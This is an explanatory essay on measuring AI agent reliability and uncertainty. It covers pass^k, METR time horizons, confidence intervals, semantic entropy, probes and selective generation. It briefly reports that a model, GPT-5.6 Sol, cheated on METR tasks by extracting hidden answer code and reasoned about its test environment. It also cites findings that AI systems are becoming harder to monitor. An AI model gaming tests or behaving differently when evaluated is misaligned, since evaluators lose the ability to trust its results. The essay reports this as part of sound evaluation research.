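The most obvious cause of variation between runs is sampling, which draws each token at random. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws, but the output can still vary because rounding errors can differ from run to run.

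The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it rounds after each addition. Suppose it keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A language model's logits come from many such sums, and the order of addition can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost tied tokens ranks first, and the texts diverge from there.

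In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on 15 models five times on every task. They set the temperature to zero except for the reasoning models, where providers didn't allow it. Agents that solved a task once often failed it on another run.

Users also phrase the same request differently, and repeating one prompt does not measure how much that matters. An agent might handle "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan". Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, then divided an agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original wording. An agent that fell from 80% to 68% would score 0.85. The models differed a lot on this measure, although most performed well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the data format. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from paraphrases that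 slightly changed the task.

### The chance that every attempt succeeds

The pass@k score for generated code gives credit if any of $k$ attempts works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed the opposite measure, pass^k, which is the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. If an agent tries a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, $\binom{c}{k}$ of the $\binom{n}{k}$ possible selections of $k$ runs contain only successes. The estimate is therefore

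$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the evaluator averages it over all the tasks. With 8 successes in 10 runs and $k = 5$, it is 56/252, or 22%. The same runs give a pass@5 of 100%, because only two runs failed and any five must include a success.

Raising the success rate to the fifth power gives 33% instead. This shortcut is biased for the same reason as the one for pass@k, but its results are too high on average rather than too low.

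Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. An agent that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^5 of 80%. An agent with an 80% chance of solving each task on every run has a pass^5 of 33%.

A programmer who asks for five drafts and tests each one needs only one that works, so pass@5 is the right measure. A company whose agent answers each customer once cannot discard bad attempts. The chance that one customer gets a correct outcome is pass^1, the ordinary success rate, and the chance that $k$ customers with the same request all get one is pass^k. The company might prefer the first of the two agents above, since its staff could learn which requests to handle themselves.

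How much consistency matters also depends on whether anyone checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *READY or Not* that pass^k doesn't measure how much checking is needed. In their test on 750 questions about patients' records, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

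### From τ-bench to current agents

Yao and colleagues at the software company Sierra built τ-bench to test customer-service agents. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. GPT-4 plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only make the return or the exchange, she will choose whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know how much each would save.

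The agent talks to her, consults the shop's rules, and uses software tools to look up and change orders. Afterwards, a program checks whether the database matches the only correct final state and whether the agent told her the two amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. Because the program checks only these results, the conversation can take any course and the evaluator does not need a judge. But the check misses some faults. For example, an agent that returned the bottle without asking her to confirm would break the shop's rules and could still pass.

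The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, solved 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance of solving every shop task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks quite dependably and others hardly ever. Some of the variation between runs came from the simulated customer, which ran at a temperature of 1 while the agent ran at 0.

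Those models are long out of date, and Rabanser and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. They used only the other 26. Faulty answer keys can distort a measure of consistency, because an agent that does the right thing on every run can be marked wrong each time and so appear to fail consistently.

Newer tests still show a gap between solving a task sometimes and solving it every time. On *E-Bench* (2026), which evaluates agents on tasks in real software products, the best model, Kimi K3, averaged 74%. It solved 59% of the tasks in all three runs, failed 12% in all three, and had mixed results on the other 29%. GPT-5.5 solved 83% at least once but only 58% every time.

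*SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the τ-bench tests in Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^3 by the average success rate. This ratio is about 0.80 for Kimi K3's results on E-Bench. The ratio means little without the success rate, because an agent that always solved the same 20% of tasks and no others would score a perfect 1.

The choice of measure can also determine whether a test separates good agents from mediocre ones. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) cites results from another test, APIFlow-Bench, in which agents' scores spanned 44 points when they had to succeed in all five runs, but only 7 points when they had to succeed in at least one.

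### Has reliability risen as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, and divided reliability into four parts.

| Part | What it covers | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and cost about the same | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with changed conditions | Accuracy after paraphrasing, tool failures or format changes, divided by the original accuracy |
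| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | The average squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
| Severity of failure | How much harm the agent does when it breaks a rule | A model judge's count of violations, weighted by seriousness |

They averaged the first three into an overall score but kept severity separate, because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

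Across models released over 24 months, the overall score rose only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, a set of 165 general tasks such as finding information on the web. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench. Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

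Part of this slow progress may come from the way the researchers scored consistency. If $p$ is an agent's success rate on a task, its score for consistent outcomes on that task is

$$(2p - 1)^2$$

which is 1 if the agent always succeeds, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 1 again if it always fails. An agent that used to fail a task in all five runs and now solves it in four of them drops from 1 to 0.36, although any customer would prefer the new version. Its pass^2 on that task rises from 0 to 60%. The formula does what the researchers intended, which was to separate consistency from ability, but a flat score doesn't mean that users are no better off. Nor does it explain why many models still stumble over a paraphrase.

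### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* instead relates an agent's chance of success to the length of the task. METR first estimates how long a human expert takes on each of its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates. Both measure difficulty in human working time, and the agent usually finishes much faster.

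Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column is the first horizon divided by the second.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) | 4 |
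| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 6 |

Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is almost twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but its 80% horizon is shorter. The intervals are too wide to tell which model is better at either level. Still, anyone who gives an agent 12-hour tasks because of its 50% horizon can expect about half of them to fail.

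METR reports that the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, has grown about as fast as the 50% horizon. This doesn't contradict Rabanser and colleagues, because the 80% horizon doesn't measure consistency. An agent can reach 80% by solving the same four tasks out of five on every run, or by solving every task on four runs out of five. Agents can now do much longer tasks at a given success rate and still be erratic on tasks near the limit of their ability.

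Many users would want a success rate of 99%, but METR does not publish a horizon for it. On METR's curve, where $t$ is the task length, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls,

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Claude Opus 4.6's two horizons imply a $\beta$ of about 0.6, which would put its 99% horizon at roughly 20 seconds. This extrapolates far beyond what the data can support. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. If 2% of the tasks had faulty tests, even a perfect agent would score only 98%.

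The curve also assumes that each time the human completion time doubles, a task gets harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

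For some newer models, the result depends mainly on what counts as a success. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

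In November 2026 METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

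### How precise is a pass rate?

A pass rate measured on a sample of tasks is an estimate, and an evaluator should report its margin of error. For $T$ independent tasks with one run each and a pass rate of $p$, the usual 95% confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{T}}$$

If an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks, the formula gives a pass rate of 50%, plus or minus about 10 points. The formula is inaccurate near 0% and 100%. If an agent passes all 20 of its tasks, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though an agent with a true pass rate of 86% would pass all 20 about one time in 20.

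Six runs of one task are not equivalent to six independent tasks. If we run the 100 tasks six times each and put 600 into the formula, the resulting margin of 4 points is too small. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. On the first two thirds, the extra runs gave the same result as the first run.

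The correct calculation separates the variation between tasks from the variation between runs. If $p_t$ is the agent's true success rate on task $t$ and each task has $K$ runs, the variance of the overall pass rate is

$$\frac{1}{T}\left[\text{Var}(p_t) + \frac{\text{average of } p_t(1-p_t)}{K}\right]$$

More runs reduce only the second term. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of success on each of the mixed tasks. With 100 tasks, the margin falls from 9.8 points with one run each to 8.3 with six, and no number of runs would bring it below 8.0. Using 600 different tasks once each would reduce it to 4. An evaluator can calculate the margin without knowing the true success rates, by averaging the runs for each task and using the spread of the 100 averages.

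Repeated runs are more useful for measuring how an agent does on one fixed set of tasks. In the same example, running each task six times would measure the agent's average on those 100 tasks to within about 2 points. To decide how many runs were enough, *VitaBench* (2025) used 32 runs and calculated how much averages over fewer runs differed from the average of all 32. This measures how stable a score on VitaBench is, but not how well the agent would do on new tasks.

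### Repeating the same mistake

A system can be consistent and still be wrong. A chatbot that has learned an outdated voting deadline may give it in all of 100 runs, and GPT-5 failed every run on a third of the METR tasks. Disagreement between samples is a useful warning sign, but even when samples agree, the evaluator has to check the answer against a reference, a source document or a test.

A model that is consistently right in tests may still behave differently in use if it can tell testing from use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. Such a difference may also be getting harder to notice. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on pre-release tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

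## Estimating how uncertain a model is about what it wrote

Repeated runs on a test set show how consistent a system is in general, but a user with a single answer needs a score for that answer. The score must be available before anyone has checked the answer, and it should usually be worse when the answer is wrong. Researchers get such scores from four sources.

| Where the score comes from | Access it needs | Cost | Main weakness |
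|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token in the answer | Almost nothing | Mixes doubt about wording with doubt about content |
| The model's statement of its confidence | The text alone, or the probability of one extra token | One short extra request | Quality varies greatly between models |
| Disagreement between samples | The text alone | Usually 5 to 20 extra answers | Misses errors that the model repeats |
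| Internal states | The network's activations, so usually open weights | Labelled examples and training, then very little per answer | Gets worse on questions unlike the training examples |

Researchers mostly compare uncertainty scores using AUROC, a measure that Hendrycks and Gimpel applied to classifiers. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen right answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, a score with a high AUROC can still be badly calibrated.

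### The probability of the text itself

A language model computes a probability for each token as it writes, so using these probabilities to score its uncertainty takes little extra computation. The evaluator can use either their product or, to correct for length, their geometric mean (length normalisation). A variant, mean token entropy, measures how widely the probability is spread over the whole vocabulary at each step, averaged over the text.

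Whether to normalise for length depends on the answers. Kuhn and colleagues found that normalising made no difference on TriviaQA, where the reference answers are a word or a short phrase, but made a large difference on CoQA, where models answer questions about a passage and the answers vary more in length.

These simple scores can be hard to beat on short answers. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) had people label the answers of four small open models and compared seven uncertainty scores. Sequence probability, plain or normalised, performed best in 3 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, with an AUROC of up to 0.88.

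For long answers, whether a text's probability indicates its accuracy can depend on the model. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had models write biographies and correlated the normalised probability of each text with the share of its claims that were true. The correlation was 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for both Gemini models they tested. A developer who switches models could easily find that a once useful score no longer helps, and some providers don't return token probabilities at all.

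### Asking the model how sure it is

Another option that takes little compute is to have the model state a confidence, such as "90%", after its answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) showed in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that a model could learn to do this. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each followed by GPT-3's own answer and a confidence. They set the confidence to GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem, so if GPT-3 got 30% of a certain kind of subtraction right, every example of that kind was labelled 30%.

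They then tested the model on other kinds of arithmetic and scored the average squared gap between its confidence and the outcome, so lower was better. On questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", stated confidence scored 22.0%, while the probability of the answer scored 37.4%. This makes sense because a model that spreads its probability over dozens of valid primes gives each one a low probability. The order reversed on multiplication and division, which have only one right answer. There, the answer's probability scored 10.4%, while stated confidence scored 15.5%, about the same as giving one fixed confidence for every question (15.3%).

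In a related method, P(True), the evaluator shows the model its answer, often with other answers sampled from the model, and asks whether the answer is true. The score is the probability the model assigns to the token "True", so the evaluator needs access to that one probability.

Results for stated confidence vary widely among newer models. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) rates it on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding answers at random and 1 means discarding them in the best possible order. On questions with one right answer, GPT-4.1's stated confidence scores 0.86, but Llama-3.1-8B's scores only 0.43. Yet for the same Llama model, Ilia and Aziz found that stated confidence was the best of their seven scores on trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.92. The two measures aren't interchangeable, but the contrast suggests that the questions and the prompt matter as well as the model. Developers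 should test stated confidence on the intended task before showing it to users.

### Semantic entropy

An evaluator can estimate a model's uncertainty by sampling several answers to the same question, without relying on the model's stated confidence. If ten answers disagree, most of them are probably wrong. But a simple comparison of wording counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures disagreement in meaning instead.

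The evaluator first samples answers to the question, typically ten. A small entailment classifier then compares them in pairs, and two answers go into the same group only if each follows from the other. The comparison includes the question, because "Paris" on its own isn't a statement and nothing follows from it. Ten answers require at most 45 comparisons, and in practice fewer, since a new answer only has to match one member of a group to join it. This step takes little compute compared with generating the answers.

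The probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers $s$ in its group, given the question $x$:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

and semantic entropy is the entropy of these sums:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

In the earlier example, the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Over the three wordings, using natural logarithms, the entropy is

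$$-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.94$$

The first two answers mean the same thing, so their group has a probability of 0.9, and the entropy over meanings is

$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.33$$

If the second answer had been "Rome", no two answers would have shared a meaning, and both figures would have been 0.94.

This calculation uses the probability of every possible answer, but an evaluator has only a sample. To estimate the entropy from the sample, Kuhn and colleagues average the logarithms over the groups they found:

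$$SE(x) \approx -\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i=1}^{|C|} \log p(C_i \mid x)$$

where $|C|$ is the number of groups. They describe this as an unbiased estimate, but as printed it doesn't match the definition, because a rare meaning counts as much as a common one. For the two groups in the example it gives 1.20 instead of 0.33. Averaging over the ten samples instead of the groups would fix the problem. With nine answers of "Paris" and one of "London", that average is 0.33.

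*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), a journal version by the same team, adds a simpler variant. It uses the share of samples in each group as that group's probability, instead of using token probabilities. For example, nine answers of "Paris" and one of "London" give an entropy of 0.33. The variant works with any chatbot that returns text, and it did about as well in tests as the version that uses token probabilities.

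### How well it detects wrong answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four open models from the OPT family, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, using about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Just counting the different meanings did nearly as well on TriviaQA (0.79) but much worse on CoQA (0.66). When the model got a TriviaQA question wrong, its ten answers had 3.9 different meanings on average, compared with 1.9 when it was right.

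They also labelled 300 generated answers by hand to check the grouping step, which was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. At low sampling temperatures the answers hardly varied, and at high ones more of them were wrong. A temperature of 0.5 worked best on TriviaQA.

The journal version covered newer models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, including biology and school mathematics. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for ordinary entropy over wordings.

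Grouping can go wrong even when the answers are simple. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so the method flagged a correct answer. Whether a year and a full date count as the same answer depends on what the user wanted to know.

### Errors that the model repeats

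The chatbot with the outdated voting deadline would give the same wrong date in all ten samples. The samples would then form one group with probability 1, so the semantic entropy would be $-1 \times \log 1 = 0$, the lowest possible value. The wrong date would count as more certain under this method than the nine-to-one split over the capital of France.

Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change for no good reason. In their example, a model names the right target of the drug sotorasib on some runs and a wrong one on others. The method does not cover common misconceptions, errors from faulty training data, or systematic errors of reasoning.

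How much that matters depends on how common each kind of error is. Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations must be a large share of errors, because semantic entropy beat a trained classifier that could in principle detect other errors as well. The inference is rather weak, since that classifier may have been poor at detecting either kind.

### Reading the internal states

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. The last layer's hidden state at each token determines the probabilities of the next token. A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and predicts whether the model's answer is right. Training a probe requires a few thousand answers that someone has marked right or wrong, but the trained probe needs only one run of the model per answer.

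Hidden states should be at least as informative as the other sources. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that token probabilities are a function of the last hidden state, and that the spread of meanings depends on those probabilities. Each step can lose information about whether the answer is right but cannot add any.

To see how much gets lost, they trained classifiers on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The simplest classifier used the meanings of 20 sampled answers, and the others added token probabilities and then hidden states. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on PopQA, a set of factual questions, where AUROC rose from 0.922 to 0.929 with token probabilities and to 0.965 with hidden states. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA it rose only from 0.882 to 0.899, and on a multiple-choice test there was almost no gain.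 Hidden states helped most with confident errors, which semantic entropy misses.

Those results look better than the ones in the 2024 comparison, where a classifier trained on hidden states had an average AUROC of 0.69, well behind semantic entropy and about level with the other two methods. But that classifier used only the final hidden state, while the probes of Liang and colleagues also used information from 20 samples. The 2024 classifier did even worse when its training questions came from a different collection than the test questions. This is a serious drawback in practice, because users ask about things the developer didn't anticipate. Also, only the company that runs a closed model can read its hidden states.

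### Scoring the claims in a long text

A single score for a biography doesn't show which sentence to check. Long texts also vary for harmless reasons. Farquhar and colleagues noticed that if a model rewrites a sentence of a biography, the new sentence may be about the person's family instead of their job, so the two sentences can differ in meaning without either being wrong.

The remedy is to split the text into claims, as evaluators of summaries do, and score each claim separately. Bouchard and colleagues compared several ways of doing this with five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The models wrote biographies and short texts on chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each model answered every prompt once and then ten more times. To find out which claims were true, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare them with Wikipedia.

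The simplest method for claims asks how strongly each of the other responses supports the claim. For a claim $s$ and $m$ other responses $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the score is

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} p(y_j \text{ entails } s)$$

If eight of ten other biographies clearly say the person was born in Warsaw and two don't mention a birthplace, the claim scores about 0.8. A more elaborate method builds a network that links every claim to the responses supporting it, and scores each claim by how central it is. The third approach extends semantic entropy. A model turns each claim into a question and answers it several times, and the evaluator measures how far the answers agree.

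| Method | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Support from other responses | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Network of claims and responses | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Questions about each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

The network's advantage on biographies was at most about 0.01, which hardly justifies the extra work. Scoring whole sentences was less accurate than scoring claims, with a best AUROC of 0.57 to 0.72 depending on the model and texts.

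Checking claims by asking questions worked badly because many claims can't be turned into a question with only one correct answer. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". If the question is what her profession was, a model's answers might include comedian, writer and presenter. Each would be correct, but the disagreement makes the claim look doubtful. Asking whether she was an actor reveals the answer. Farquhar and colleagues got better results with this approach on 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, probably because those claims were broader.

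The question method also takes far more calls to a language model. A typical response contained about 25 claims. Checking them against other responses takes 11 extra calls, ten to generate those responses and one to split the text. The question method takes about 176, with one question per claim and six answers to each question, although most of the answers are short. Checking claims against five other responses worked nearly as well as checking them against ten.

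Removing low-scoring claims can also make a text more accurate. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of true claims rose from 72% to about 90%. In a set of 100 claims, that would remove about 23 of the 28 false ones, but also about 27 true ones. Bouchard and colleagues warn that the edited text will look more confident than it should, because readers no longer see the doubtful claims. The scores are also better for ranking claims than for estimating how likely each one is to be true. Few of the methods had a calibration error below 0.1, so a score of 0.8 doesn't reliably mean that a claim is 80% likely to be true.

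### Missing knowledge, several right answers and ambiguous questions

The problem in the Katherine Ryan example is a general one. Answers can disagree because the model lacks the fact or because the question has several right answers. If someone asks for a desert animal and a model gives four different correct answers equally often, the semantic entropy is $\ln 4$, or 1.39, far above the 0.33 in the capital of France example.

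Scores based on agreement between repeated answers can overstate confidence when a question is ambiguous. If a user asks when "the president" signed "the treaty", a model may assume a particular president and treaty and give the same date ten times. The scores then indicate high confidence, even though the model should have responded with a clarifying question.

*Why Don't You Know?* measured both effects with 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a single right answer, another accepted any of several, and the third was missing information needed to answer it. People checked every question and rewrote many of them. The study tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models. The table shows four of them, averaged over the models, on the same scale from random (0) to perfect (1). The last column mixes single-answer questions with ambiguous ones, for which only a request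 for clarification counted as right.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | With ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Semantic density | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

Semantic density combines token probabilities with the similarity between samples. It performed best when missing knowledge was the only source of uncertainty, because the two signals then agree. When a question has several right answers, both signals are unreliable, and combining them doesn't help. The performance of stated confidence fell the most on average, though it fell little for GPT-4.1. On the mix with ambiguous questions, stated confidence was the best of the 16 scores for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-14B. These two models' stated confidence must have contained some information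 about the ambiguity, even though they almost never asked for clarification.

The five models are no longer new, but a smaller test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 found the same decline. That test covered only scores that can be computed from text alone.

To choose the right response, a developer has to know why the model is uncertain. If the model lacks a fact, it can search for it. If the question is ambiguous, it should prompt the user to clarify, and if several answers are right, it can give any one of them. None of the 16 scores distinguishes between these cases.

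### Confident failures in code

Programs are a harder test for uncertainty scores, because a small error can break a program that otherwise looks normal. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a function that must compare every pair of elements in a list. One generated program did so, while another compared only neighbouring elements and failed the tests. The two programs had almost the same average token probability.

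The researchers studied four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, OpenCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder. The models wrote short Python functions for the problems in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which use the enlarged sets of tests from EvalPlus. For each program, the researchers computed 17 uncertainty scores during generation, including token probabilities, disagreement between samples and the verdict of another model. They computed six more from the prompt alone.

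AUROC measures how well a score separates failing programs from passing ones, with 0.5 being chance. For each combination of model and problem set, the best score taken during generation had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70. Scores taken before generation mostly had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.62, and none exceeded 0.70. No single score was best for every combination, so a developer couldn't know in advance which one to use.

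On BigCodeBench, a harder collection of 1,140 problems that use many software libraries, a model's confidence could be higher in failing programs than in passing ones. CodeLlama gave its tokens an average probability of 95.6% in failing programs and 94.3% in passing ones. Overall, 6.5% of its programs passed the tests, but none of the 10% with the highest confidence did.

Recalibration, which adjusts a score to match the observed rate of success, corrected the average level of confidence but didn't make it much easier to tell which programs would fail. On MBPP+ it reduced the average squared gap between CodeLlama's confidence and the outcome from 0.459 to 0.248. CodeLlama solved 46% of these problems, so assigning every program a 46% chance of passing would also give an average squared gap of 0.248 (0.46 × 0.54).

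Training a model to follow instructions could make the problem worse. For OpenCoder, it raised the average token probability in failing programs from 87% to 92% but did not improve the separation between failing and working programs. DeepSeek-Coder also became more confident in its failures, though its confidence became somewhat more informative. Telling the models to answer "I don't know" unless they were more than 95% sure didn't work reliably either. In one case, OpenCoder was asked for a program to check whether a number was the difference of two squares, and it confidently wrote one that checked for a sum.

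In the two models whose hidden states the researchers examined, these were more spread out for failing programs than for passing ones in many of the middle and later layers. The result is hopeful, but the researchers call it exploratory and did not build a detector from it.

Rathnasuriya and Yang did not test frontier models, which are much larger and solve far more of these problems, or agents, which can test their code by running it. The results are a good reason to distrust token probabilities as a check on code from small open models, but they don't show how well the same scores would work for the systems that most programmers now use.

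### Testing the uncertainty scores

Calculating an AUROC requires labelling each output as right or wrong. Tests do this for code, but for text researchers usually rely on an automatic judge. Ilia and Aziz reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation published between 2020 and early 2026. Of these, 61 used an automatic judge, and only 14 of those 61 compared the judge's decisions with people's.

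A judge's mistakes do most damage to the best scores. Imagine 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and an uncertainty score that ranks all the right ones above all the wrong ones. Its AUROC is 1. Now a judge mistakenly marks ten of the right answers, chosen at random, as wrong. The judge's "wrong" pile holds 60 answers, ten of which really belong with the right ones, and the measured AUROC drops to

$$\frac{50 \times 1 + 10 \times 0.5}{60} \approx 0.92$$

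A useless score would stay at 0.5, so the difference between them shrinks.

Real judges make systematic mistakes, which can favour one uncertainty score over another. Ilia and Aziz cite earlier work that identified length as a common cause. If a judge tends to reject long answers, and an uncertainty score also gives them low confidence, the two will agree even when the answers are right. The score then gets credit for detecting errors that don't exist.

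Their experiments first used human labels as the standard, then replaced them with labels from various automatic judges. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 with human labels. The AUROC fell by an average of 0.11 with good judges and 0.22 with mediocre ones, which moved stated confidence from first place to about fourth. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary entropy had the lowest AUROC of the seven scores with human labels, at 0.67. With poor judges, which can include exact matching, its AUROC rose to about 0.96 and it usually ranked first.

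With the human labels, no method was best overall. Stated confidence, P(True), sequence probability and a measure of how rarely other samples contradict the answer each came first in three of the 12 combinations, and semantic entropy came first in none. The experiment used small models and only 100 questions per combination, so it doesn't overturn the larger comparisons that favoured semantic entropy, but it is a reason to be careful with them. The 2023 tests counted an answer as right if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was above 0.3. Ilia and Aziz found that this rule was only mediocre at identifying correct trivia answers from Llama-3.1-8B. However, Kuhn and colleagues got similar results with other matching rules, and the 2024 study checked its automatic labels against people's.

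Judges of nearly equal accuracy ranked the seven uncertainty scores quite differently, so choosing the judge that agrees best with people is not enough. Ilia and Aziz recommend labelling a sample of answers by hand and checking whether the judge ranks the uncertainty scores in the same order as the human labels do. In their experiments, fairly few labels were enough to tell good judges from bad ones.

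## Deciding when to withhold an output

A developer who has an uncertainty score for every output can use it to decide which outputs users see. Releasing only the outputs whose uncertainty is below a threshold is called selective generation, by analogy with selective prediction in classifiers.

To set it up, the developer runs the system on a sample of requests, scores each output, and has people or tests mark it right or wrong. They then choose a threshold. In use, the system releases an output if its score reaches the threshold and withholds it otherwise. Suppose the sample contains ten outputs, and a higher score means more confidence:

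| Score | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |

Without a threshold, 30% of the outputs are wrong. Three possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Released | Coverage | Wrong outputs released | Error rate among released | Right outputs withheld |
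|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 90% | 2 | 22% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% | 4 |

An error rate means little without the coverage, because a system can reach a low error rate by answering almost nothing. A stricter threshold can also raise the error rate. At 0.85 the system would release four outputs, one of them wrong, for an error rate of 25%, which is higher than at 0.6. This happens because of errors made with high confidence, which are common in code, where Rathnasuriya and Yang found that selecting outputs by confidence often fails.

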